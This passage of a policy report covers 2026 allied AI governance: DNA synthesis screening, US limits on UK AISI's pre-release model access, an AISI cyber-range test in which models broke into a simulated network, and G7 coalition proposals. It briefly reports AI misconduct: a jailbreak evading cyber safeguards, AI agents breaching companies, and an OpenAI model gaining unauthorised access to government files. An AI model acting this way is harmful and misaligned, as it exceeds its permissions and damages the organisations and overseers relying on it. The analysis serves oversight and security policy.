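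| ISO 20688-2:2024 | Nobody, unless a government or customer requires it | Orders for gene fragments, genes and genomes | None of its own | Published |

Under almost all of the rules, companies are supposed to check both the sequence and the customer, and most of the rules also cover benchtop machines. They differ far more in who has to follow them. A privately funded laboratory in California can legally buy from a supplier that doesn't screen, and so can any laboratory in Britain. If the European proposal becomes law, a laboratory in France won't be able to buy from such a supplier inside the EU.

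Governments that agree on screening in principle could still run into trouble over the details. Zakaria and colleagues point out that companies and regulators use different lists, criteria and procedures for doubtful cases, so the same order can be acceptable in one place and suspicious in another. A European company that sells to American universities might eventually have to run each order through two systems, one verified by NIST and another that satisfies its own government, which would add cost without necessarily catching anyone with harmful intent.

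### When part of the market does not screen

The usual objection to partial screening is that it achieves little if a buyer refused by one company can order from another. Even if companies with 80% of sales screen their orders, someone determined to get dangerous DNA can go to the companies with the other 20%.

A rough calculation shows that extending screening to the last part of the market can reduce risk by more than its share of sales suggests, if buyers can keep trying after a refusal. Suppose companies with 80% of sales screen orders and never miss a dangerous one, and a malicious buyer who doesn't know which companies screen picks at random in proportion to sales. His chance of success within three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If companies with 95% of sales screen, it falls to about 14%, so the extra 15 percentage points of coverage remove more than two thirds of the remaining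 risk.

But if each screening company reports suspicious orders to the police, the same buyer has an 80% chance of drawing attention to himself with his first order. Partial coverage would then deter buyers fairly well, even though it does a poor job of blocking them. The reporting duties in the new American policy and the European proposal are therefore more valuable than they look. Allies could also agree to share these reports, because a report that stays with the FBI does not warn a supplier in another country. Mehta and Hopkins note that mistrust between the United States and China discourages the two countries from sharing such information. Allies should find it easier, although customer privacy and trade secrets would still be obstacles.

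The calculation also assumes that the buyer doesn't know which companies screen orders. A buyer who does know can avoid those companies, so high coverage hardly affects him. For this reason Sentinel Bio, an American charity that funds work on DNA security, wants governments and companies to keep some uncertainty about which providers might let an order through. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) calls this goal "strategic ambiguity". It is hard to reconcile with certification, because researchers who must buy from certified suppliers need to know who those suppliers are.

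Current screening coverage is hard to measure. Zakaria and colleagues cite IBBIS data showing that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. Those 69 are about 10% of companies but probably account for a much larger share of sales, since the biggest manufacturers generally screen. Some smaller companies may also screen without advertising it. Sentinel Bio's target is for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030. This is far more demanding than it first appears because it counts companies, not sales.

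Many of the companies without visible screening are in countries where no rule requires it. IBBIS interviewed people in 15 African countries, and researchers there said the providers they used did little or no screening. Zakaria and colleagues attribute this largely to missing policies, cost and unclear rules, and rarely to opposition. They warn that if rich countries set the entry requirements too high, companies elsewhere may give up on screening. They would rather every company started with basic checks and improved over time.

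This advice is sensible for spreading screening, but it conflicts with the American and European approach of raising the standard for companies that already screen. An allied agreement could serve both aims if it set a modest minimum for everyone and paid for the software and training that small companies need. Without such help, strict rules favour large companies that can spread the cost over many orders. Mehta and Hopkins see a risk that established firms will shape the rules to keep out smaller competitors.

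False alarms also limit how far screening should go. Each one delays legitimate research, such as work on a vaccine, and takes up an expert's time. Zakaria and colleagues report that cost-benefit studies in Britain and the EU favour screening, even after allowing for the concerns of companies and researchers. These studies depend heavily on estimates of how likely a deliberate epidemic is and how many people it would harm, and nobody can estimate either with much confidence. Their findings are more convincing for basic checks, which are cheap, than for the most elaborate ones.

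Complete coverage would not remove the danger either. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by 王, considers screening necessary but only one measure among many. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against natural epidemics as well as deliberate ones. Sentinel Bio also concedes that screening may become less robust than it once hoped. Monrad and colleagues, citing tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, say that the abilities of AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate unless companies update them. Their warning is more credible because they fund this work and have an interest in its continuing, yet are willing to drop it if the technology changes.

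DNA screening and model testing also depend on each other. If testers find that a new model weakens screening, DNA companies need to know quickly, in every country where they operate. Model testers normally report to the developer and their own government. An arrangement to share such findings with NIST, its foreign counterparts and the companies that write screening software would connect two kinds of cooperation that have mostly developed separately.

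### American influence on allied rules

Mehta and Hopkins argue that the United States can spread screening abroad without a treaty. American customers buy around 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign companies that want their business have to meet American requirements. A company that already screens its American orders may find it simpler to screen every order. By this reasoning, an American law could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide.

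That estimate applies to a rule covering the whole American market, which the United States doesn't have yet. Even if federal money paid for three quarters of American purchases, the new policy would directly reach only about 23–30% of the world market. The true figure is probably lower, because pharmaceutical companies are among the main buyers and mostly spend their own money. NTI adds that suppliers with both federal and private customers may choose to screen everyone, but suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost.

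There is some evidence that an industry standard for screening can spread across borders without a law, and further than any government's rules. China has no national screening rules, but two of its large providers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group led by American companies. They may have joined to protect their access to American customers, to be seen as reputable, or both. Both companies attest that they screen, which is weaker evidence than an inspection would provide.

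The case that America led is strongest for Britain, which issued its guidance a year after a similar American document. Mehta and Hopkins think informal contacts between officials helped spread the idea among several countries, including New Zealand. This is plausible but hard to test with so few countries, and New Zealand's bill has not become law.

The European proposal doesn't fit that explanation as well. The Commission published it in December 2025, when the future of the American framework was unsettled, and it would bind private companies that American rules still don't cover. European officials may have borrowed technical ideas from American guidance, but they did not wait for Washington or copy its method of enforcement. The EU is now ahead of the United States on compulsory screening for the whole market, at least on paper.

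The allies have converged on how to screen DNA orders, but not on how far to require it. American companies and technical agencies did much to shape the screening procedure, starting with the industry protocols and the 2010 guidance. Each government developed its policy on requiring screening in parallel, following its usual approach to regulation: the United States attaches conditions to its funding, the EU legislates for its market, and Britain issues guidance. None of this required the joint institutions that the allies built for testing AI models.

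The ISO standard is the easiest way to bring the rules closer together, since companies in every allied country can already use it. NIST administers the American advisory group to the ISO committee responsible for the standard, so the United States can help shape later versions. Mehta and Hopkins also suggest that governments use trade agreements to recognise each other's screening certificates. A British supplier approved at home could then sell to an American university without a second approval. After the suspension of the British technology deal, allies would probably want to keep such an arrangement out of wider trade bargaining. The new American policy is due to take full effect in October 2027 and the European law is expected the same year, so officials on both sides still have time to make their requirements compatible before companies build separate systems for each.

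## American limits on allied access to new models in 2026

Allies can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer lets them, and in 2026 the US government began to influence that decision. In June it barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and in September it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from Britain's testers until American agencies had examined them.

### The executive order of June

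On 2 June Trump signed an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Less than two weeks earlier he had postponed a White House ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

The order mainly concerns models that are good at hacking. Trump told agencies to develop classified tests of this ability and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency runs the tests. A developer can choose to give the US government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order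 Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence or permit.

A draft from May allowed the government a head start of up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

How early an ally gets access to a new model depends on whether American officials treat it as a trusted partner. The stated purpose of giving partners early access is "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". American banks and power companies fit that purpose more obviously than a foreign testing institute does, though the wording doesn't exclude an institute.

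### The cut-off of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from distributing its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had launched Fable 5 three days before the ban. It responded to the ban by disabling both models for all customers, presumably because it had no quick way to check everyone's nationality. Its older models stayed available.

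The legal basis was export control. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions American concern about "emerging and foundational technologies", a phrase from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. American export rules generally treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which would explain why the ban reached Anthropic's own offices. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the ban the first known use of export controls of its kind.

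Anthropic said officials were worried about a possible jailbreak that would bypass the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws. The company described the problem as narrow and said the government had not provided detailed written support for its position.

A ban based on nationality is an odd response to a jailbreak, which works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. A foreign intelligence service could probably also use an American's account. The ban gave time to examine the problem, but mostly because Anthropic went further than the government had asked and blocked Americans too.

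On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the debate, in which a peer also complained that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to comply. A ban on all foreign nationals would, on its face, also have stopped British testers from using the models after release.

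The end of the cut-off is harder to date than its beginning. *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a September Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, mentions that the block happened earlier in the year but does not give the date or terms on which it ended.

### The August framework

Trump's June order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary scheme, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). A White House official told reporters that the agencies had met the deadline and begun discussing next steps. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, described the tests as assessments of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. AI agents had broken into real companies a few weeks earlier, which made the subject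 topical.

The framework was still unpublished in September, so an ally without a private copy could not check how American agencies chose trusted partners or what would happen if a review took longer than planned.

### The request of September

That month, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. An institute that misses a pre-deployment test can usually test the public version later, but UK AISI could not because no version of Mythos 5.1 was on sale in Britain.

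On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. The White House did not reply to either outlet, Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

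A senior administration official told Politico anonymously that the administration limited allied access because it wanted to review new models and make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. The official added that the developers were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

This claim of a long-standing policy is hard to reconcile with Britain's earlier access. UK AISI had tested Mythos and Fable before their release in June, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. The official could still be right if American agencies had tested each of those models first. Britain would then always have tested second, until it lost that access in September. Bloomberg, however, called the request a change of policy.

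The connection between the request and Mythos 5.1 is also uncertain. Politico wrote that Anthropic "appears" to have gone along with the White House. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later reported without that qualification that the request had led Anthropic to shut out the British testers. Politico's caution seems wiser because, according to Bloomberg, Anthropic gave UK AISI no explanation.

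The request may also have affected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the reports to mean that UK AISI would not get to test these models, and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

The British government publicly played the matter down, saying that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies, and that AI risks "do not stop at national borders". Henry de Zoete, who runs UK AISI, had already written to a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Mythos 5.1. He stressed in the letter, which Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes, that the institute still tested some of the world's most capable models before release.

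The prime minister, Andy Burnham, was at the United Nations that week, arguing for a "single set of global principles and standards" and a leading role for UK AISI. He met Trump two days before Politico published its report. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". Burnham's government avoided an open quarrel over access, perhaps because it would have drawn attention to how much his plan depended on American goodwill.

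### The reversal of October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed course and would again let developers give UK AISI early access. Reuters repeated the report, attributing it to the newspaper, and said that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to its request for comment. In its story, published by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), Reuters interpreted the change as a softer American stance on international work on AI safety.

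Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, supported part of the account the next day. He said in a speech that Britain had worked with Washington to keep its early access, and told Bloomberg he was very confident that UK AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models. His statements confirm the outcome, but the public account of the American decision itself still depends on the Telegraph's reporting.

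It is also unclear why Washington changed course. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan himself credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which had helped ministers and technology executives to talk. The reason may also be that American agencies had finished reviewing the September models.

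Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that Washington restored access after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. The interruption probably lasted longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before either report appeared. The Telegraph described permission for the companies to share their models, not a promise to Britain that they would.

### What UK AISI has tested since

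The public record of Britain's access in the second half of 2026 is uneven.

| Model | Developer | Release | UK AISI test before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | June | Yes, according to a minister |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September | Yes, according to de Zoete |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | September, to US organisations only | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | Reportedly not |
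| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Mid-November | Yes, on 10–13 November |

The last row is the best evidence that the reversal had an effect. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, and OpenAI launched the model a few days later. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* also puts the launch in mid-November. The test shows that OpenAI was cooperating again, but not that Anthropic was, since the results UK AISI published on 1 December covered only OpenAI's models.

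Those results came from a new test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The institute's earlier simulated networks contained a weakness for models to find, but the designers did not deliberately include one in Zero Energy. The model started on a computer connected to the network but had no passwords, and it had to recover the stored form of the password that controls the research division's Windows systems.

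GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it completed, after a fault in the institute's computers interrupted another. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours at a cost of $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

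Twelve runs is a small sample, but the model solved Zero Energy in all of them. A model with a 78% success rate would do that about once in 20 sets of 12 runs, so the true rate is probably higher than 78%. This estimate applies only to this network, and chance is not the main source of uncertainty.

More importantly, UK AISI had misconfigured a router in the test, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute's admission that the models began from "a position of assumed compromise". The results are therefore good evidence of what the models can do inside a well-defended network, but weaker evidence that they can get into one.

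The network also had no security staff watching for intruders, and the testers had turned off one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most real organisations' networks.

The models might have done better with better supporting software, a larger budget or a human giving directions, so the tests could have understated their abilities. UK AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because both models did original security research and built their own tools, which it had not seen before in its simulated networks. That description fits the models' problem-solving better than their chances against a real company, which would have defenders.

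In advice prompted by the tests, Peter Haigh, a senior technology official at the NCSC, wrote that the newest models can possibly, and perhaps probably, break into some British organisations by themselves. He told organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date and to repair exposed systems within hours instead of days. He expected open-weight models to reach this level during 2027. The test results also supported OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models had reached the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety policy, so the public did not have to rely only on the company's assessment.

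According to de Zoete, UK AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. But the runs on Zero Energy may have come later, so the December results don't establish how much the British government knew about that model before the public could use it.

### The case for American review first

The administration's main argument for the limits is that they give American defenders time to make repairs. A model that can break into a well-defended network can also help the network's owner find and fix its weak points. Whoever gets the model first has a head start, which shrinks as more people get access. If an American agency needs three weeks to fix a flaw that a new model has found, it has good reason to want that time before anyone else can find the same flaw.

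Britain's experience supports the idea that early access helps defenders. Narayan said in his October speech that frontier AI had helped two government trial projects find over 1,000 possible security flaws, NDTV Profit reported. The United States has far more systems to check. It also has a security reason to limit early access, because testers often work with versions whose safeguards are off, and every extra group of testers is another possible source of a leak.

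The argument is much stronger for delaying a public release than for excluding an allied institute. UK AISI has a small number of testers and no reason to attack American systems. Letting them work alongside American testers would add little danger if they kept their findings confidential. The argument is weaker still for the models of 22 September. If customers in Britain could already use those models, withholding them from British government testers did nothing to protect American networks.

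### The case against it

Limiting allied access means that fewer people look for problems in new models. When the American and British institutes both tested Sonnet and o1 in 2024, they chose different tasks and formed different impressions of the models' hacking ability. CAISI is also much smaller than UK AISI. The National Security Agency can do much more, but its tests are classified, so outsiders cannot know whether those tests would have caught what Zero Energy caught.

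American review can also use up the time available for British tests. Suppose a developer finishes a model and plans to launch it 35 days later. If American agencies take the full 30 days, UK AISI has five days left, about as long as it spent on GPT-6.2 Astra in November. With only 30 days before launch, the developer would have to postpone the launch or skip the British test, and a company racing its competitors would probably skip the test. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time.

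Even five days is short for some tests. At a typical pace, one run by GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy would take more than a third of that time. Testers can run several copies at once, but they can't use what they learn from one long run to design many others.

The damage to trust is harder to measure. Allies are exposed to American models whether or not they can test them. In the week of the White House request, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. An ally in that position has a fair claim to early warnings. If it can't count on them, it has less reason to share its own findings with Washington and more reason to look for other partners, as Britain has done.

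On balance, the case for repairs justifies a short head start with a fixed end, at least for models that are exceptionally good at hacking. The June order, with its threshold and 30-day limit, roughly describes such a system. The September request, as Politico reported it, covered new models in general and had no deadline.

### Access without a legal guarantee

UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on developers' goodwill, and in 2026 it became clear that Washington could also limit its access. Washington could do this through a request that companies were not legally bound to follow or an export order that they had to obey. The June order probably made the September request more persuasive, because Anthropic had seen the Commerce Department shut off its newest products at very short notice, and neither company would have wanted to be the target of another order.

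A British law would solve only part of the problem. Parliament could require developers to submit new models to UK AISI before selling them in Britain, which would help if a company was merely reluctant. But if Washington had banned the export of a model, its developer would have to break American law to comply, and would more likely leave the British market. The EU's AI Office would face the same difficulty despite its stronger powers.

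Only the US government could give a more useful guarantee. It could name UK AISI as a trusted partner under the August framework, or exempt allied testers from future export bans. Trump or a later president could still withdraw such a commitment, as the suspended technology deal with Britain suggests, but doing so openly would be harder than making a private request to two companies.

The British government's secrecy about model testing makes lost access hard to notice. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Confidentiality may help keep developers cooperative, but it also meant that the public learned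 about September's problems mainly from press reports and a letter to a committee.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help Britain's private AI testing industry grow and do more research on, for example, how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. This would be a sensible precaution, and some of the work doesn't require unreleased models. But it would not replace the November test, because the NCSC's advice was useful partly because it described the newest models' abilities within weeks of their launch.

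### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Two American initiatives that autumn might have given allies more secure access to new models. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, set up internal teams to check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor, and have a committee of independent board members oversee all of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes no role for foreign governments, and a company could keep every promise without showing a model to UK AISI.

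Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, on 4 October to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. At their first official meeting, on 15 October, the officials adopted a charter that started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. By that count they have until 12 February 2027. They also agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers.

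The Force's announced remit is domestic. Trump said it would ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". He told it to work with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, but did not list allied governments. The advisers' report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control of AI models. Allies have an interest in all these topics, but cooperation with allies is not among them.

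The Force could still affect Britain's access. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will run a working group on the accord. Cairncross's office made the September request. If the group sets expectations for outside evaluations, the two men will be well placed to decide whether an allied institute can carry them out.

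Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the Force's vice chairs, is building a system for AI companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force has told companies that it will not tolerate delays in reporting, but it did not discuss any new rules at its first meeting. Allies would benefit if Washington passed these warnings on, because a jailbreak that works in the United States will also work in allied countries.

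## The proposal for a US-led coalition at the 2026 G7 summit

At the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of his main competitors proposed that the United States lead a coalition of democracies to set rules and standards for AI. Five days before the summit's last day, the US Commerce Department had cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. On that last day, 17 June, Amodei had lunch with President Trump and the leaders of several of the countries affected. The governments did not adopt the proposal, but ministers were still discussing versions of it in the autumn.

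### Who attended, and how the proposals became known

Trump brought Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea attended as guests. About a dozen technology executives also attended, including Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* also lists executives from Meta, Salesforce and smaller developers such as Mistral AI of France, Cohere of Canada and Sakana AI of Japan.

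The lunch was closed to reporters, so most of what the public knows about it is second-hand. Two anonymous sources told CNBC about Amodei's and Hassabis's proposals. Altman's remarks, and some of other people's, come from a briefing by OpenAI. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that there was "a coalescing" of countries and companies around the idea of a forum for standards.

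OpenAI had proposed that forum, so Lehane's account of its popularity deserves some caution. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, partly supported that account the next day when he spoke of "a consensus" on finding a way to align standards between democracies (Hemmadi, 2026). But a country can want common standards without wanting the United States to lead the work.

### What the companies proposed

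Amodei named three areas in which countries should cooperate:

- "structured access" to frontier models, which usually means letting approved users work with a model under set conditions without giving them a copy
- trade in chips and critical components that excludes China
- the risks of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence.

Hassabis wanted "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). CNBC's sources presented Hassabis and Amodei as making a joint case for American leadership, but attributed the focus on safety testing, biosecurity and model evaluation only to Amodei.

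Altman's proposal was more about testing. He called for an international forum that would establish globally accepted testing standards, provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", and give nations a place to cooperate. OpenAI did not say in the text it released who should lead the forum, though Lehane told reporters that the United States would.

The proposal changed after the summit. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) quotes a Financial Times article by Altman in which the forum is explicitly US-led. The forum would also make the technology available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules", so non-members might not get access to models. Lehane had suggested something similar on the day of the lunch, when he described common standards as a pathway to "ongoing and continued access".

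PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) compared the proposed coalition to "a kind of NATO for AI". The comparison fits Amodei's list fairly well, since the list is mostly about security and keeping technology from a rival. But a treaty obliges NATO's members to help each other, whereas nobody in the accounts of the lunch proposed that the United States promise to keep its models available.

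All three companies had something to gain. Anthropic was negotiating with the Commerce Department to get its products back on sale, and an agreed system of access for allies would have helped. OpenAI and Google also sell their models abroad and would spend less on complying with one set of tests than with a different set in each country. Amodei asked the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" in their rules. Keeping chips from China would also hold back Chinese developers, who compete with all three. These interests may explain why access and uniform rules were so prominent in the proposals, though they don't make the proposals bad.

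Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere had more reason to be wary, because whoever controls a standard can gain commercial power over everyone else. If American officials and companies wrote the tests, American engineers would understand them best, and customers might treat a pass as proof of quality. A French company could then have to pay to meet requirements that its competitors had designed around their own products.

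### How governments responded

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was the most favourable. According to CNBC's sources, he agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, though his office did not respond to the network's request for comment. Canada has its own AI developer, Cohere, but depends on American companies for the most capable models. A body with rules would give Canada at least some say over those models.

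President Emmanuel Macron of France, the summit's host, also wanted democracies to set common standards, but he was more worried about American control. He said the Anthropic ban had shown what was at stake. He warned that if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight, the American companies that lead in AI would ultimately suffer. ICTbusiness' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group* reports that he also called for stronger regulation. France has a commercial interest in Mistral, which may gain customers when American models look unreliable.

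European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that Europeans' use of the best models was in both sides' interest. "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected," she said. She also praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly. She was asking for access, and is not reported to have supported American leadership on standards. The Commission has its own legal powers over models and would presumably be reluctant to let a foreign-led body define what a good test is.

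India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said democracies needed frontier models to protect their critical infrastructure, according to people familiar with the talks. In his June order, Trump had given a similar reason for offering "trusted partners" early access.

Trump called the meeting "excellent" and said of AI that "we have to be careful with it, but we're leading China". He did not publicly commit the United States to founding a coalition. The proposal fitted his administration's wish to set global standards and sell American AI, but a coalition with binding rules would have limited what Washington could do to its allies.

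Reuters reported in *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, published by The Straits Times, that the leaders also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models. Reuters wrote that the partners could be countries or companies and would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences. The scheme might have given allies a way around the ban, but the leaders only discussed it.

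### What the G7 agreed in writing

The G7's texts of 2026 are much more modest than the companies' proposals.

| Date | Text | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May | Declaration by digital ministers | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats; further talks on how members assess AI risk |
| 17 June | Leaders' joint statement | Closer coordination on advanced AI; studies of its effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs |
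| 17 June | Leaders' call on protecting minors online | Safety settings for chatbots; age checks; parental controls |
| 20 October | Chair's statement after a meeting of digital ministers | Loss of control and misuse; sharing information on risks and incidents; a possible high-level group |

At the May meeting in Paris, the ministers agreed to further discussions on "a mutual understanding of AI risk assessment frameworks", according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*. As the title suggests, their main achievement was the agreement on protecting children. The leaders' most detailed text on digital policy at Évian was also about children. The Prime Minister's Office's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), the version Canada released, asks companies to make chatbots safer for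 young users, and the five guest countries support it.

In their joint statement, the leaders assigned finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study frontier models' economic effects. According to Reuters, this was the main concrete task. The leaders did not create a coalition or a standards body, or settle who would get access to American models.

A ministerial meeting was planned for September, but it seems to have produced no published agreement. On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts that day about a "technology stability board", which would evaluate models before release to check that they worked as intended. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reported that no such body had been launched or announced. The timing was awkward for seeking Washington's help, because Trump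 attacked AI regulation at the United Nations that same day and Canada had walked out of trade talks with the United States in August.

The digital ministers met formally online on 20 October to follow up on the May ministerial and the Évian summit, and the United States took part. This may have been the September meeting, postponed, though the officials did not describe it that way. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) summarises the statement that France issued as chair.

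The October statement goes further on safety than the earlier texts. It names two kinds of risk: unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The ministers discussed precautions developers could take at every stage, including before release. They also saw a need to coordinate the sharing of information about risks and incidents.

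A chair's statement is weaker than a joint declaration because it records a discussion and doesn't need every member to sign each promise. The ministers considered setting up a high-level group to link the G7's separate work on digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs, but did not do so. They preferred to use existing bodies, including the ten-member Network and the International Organization for Standardization, in voluntary cooperation with developers.

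Macron held another meeting on 9 November, this time with companies and a wider group of governments. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) says it continued the contacts made at Évian and notes that the US Treasury Secretary took part. The companies had asked Washington to lead five months earlier, but the United States was not among the first signatories of the resulting declaration, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

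### Who would be admitted

The companies spoke of "democratic countries", which leaves the coalition's membership unclear. Egypt's president sat next to Altman at the lunch, but few people would call Egypt a democracy. The G7 would be a convenient starting point, but it leaves out Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Kenya, which already test models together in the Network.

A coalition could instead admit countries on practical grounds, such as whether they can keep an unreleased model secure or contribute competent testers. This would suit a body that handles sensitive findings, but it would exclude many countries that use American models and have no institute, and these may be the least protected if something goes wrong. The coalition could address this by having two levels of membership, with a small group that runs sensitive tests and a larger one that receives the warnings.

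*Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026), published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, recommended something like the second level shortly before the summit. It says that the United States and Britain should share their evaluation results with other countries, that existing networks should admit more governments, and that the United States and its allies should write safety standards together. Altman's idea of rules that members must "follow" could mean standards written jointly, or rules that Washington writes and allies accept.

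### Who would run the tests

On 2 June, two weeks before the lunch, OpenAI had published a blueprint for US federal law on AI testing, parts of which concern allies. The company wants CAISI to become a permanent institution that evaluates models, certifies private assessors and coordinates with "international partners". CAISI would also work with those partners on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Private auditors would follow common standards so that an audit done for one country could count in another.

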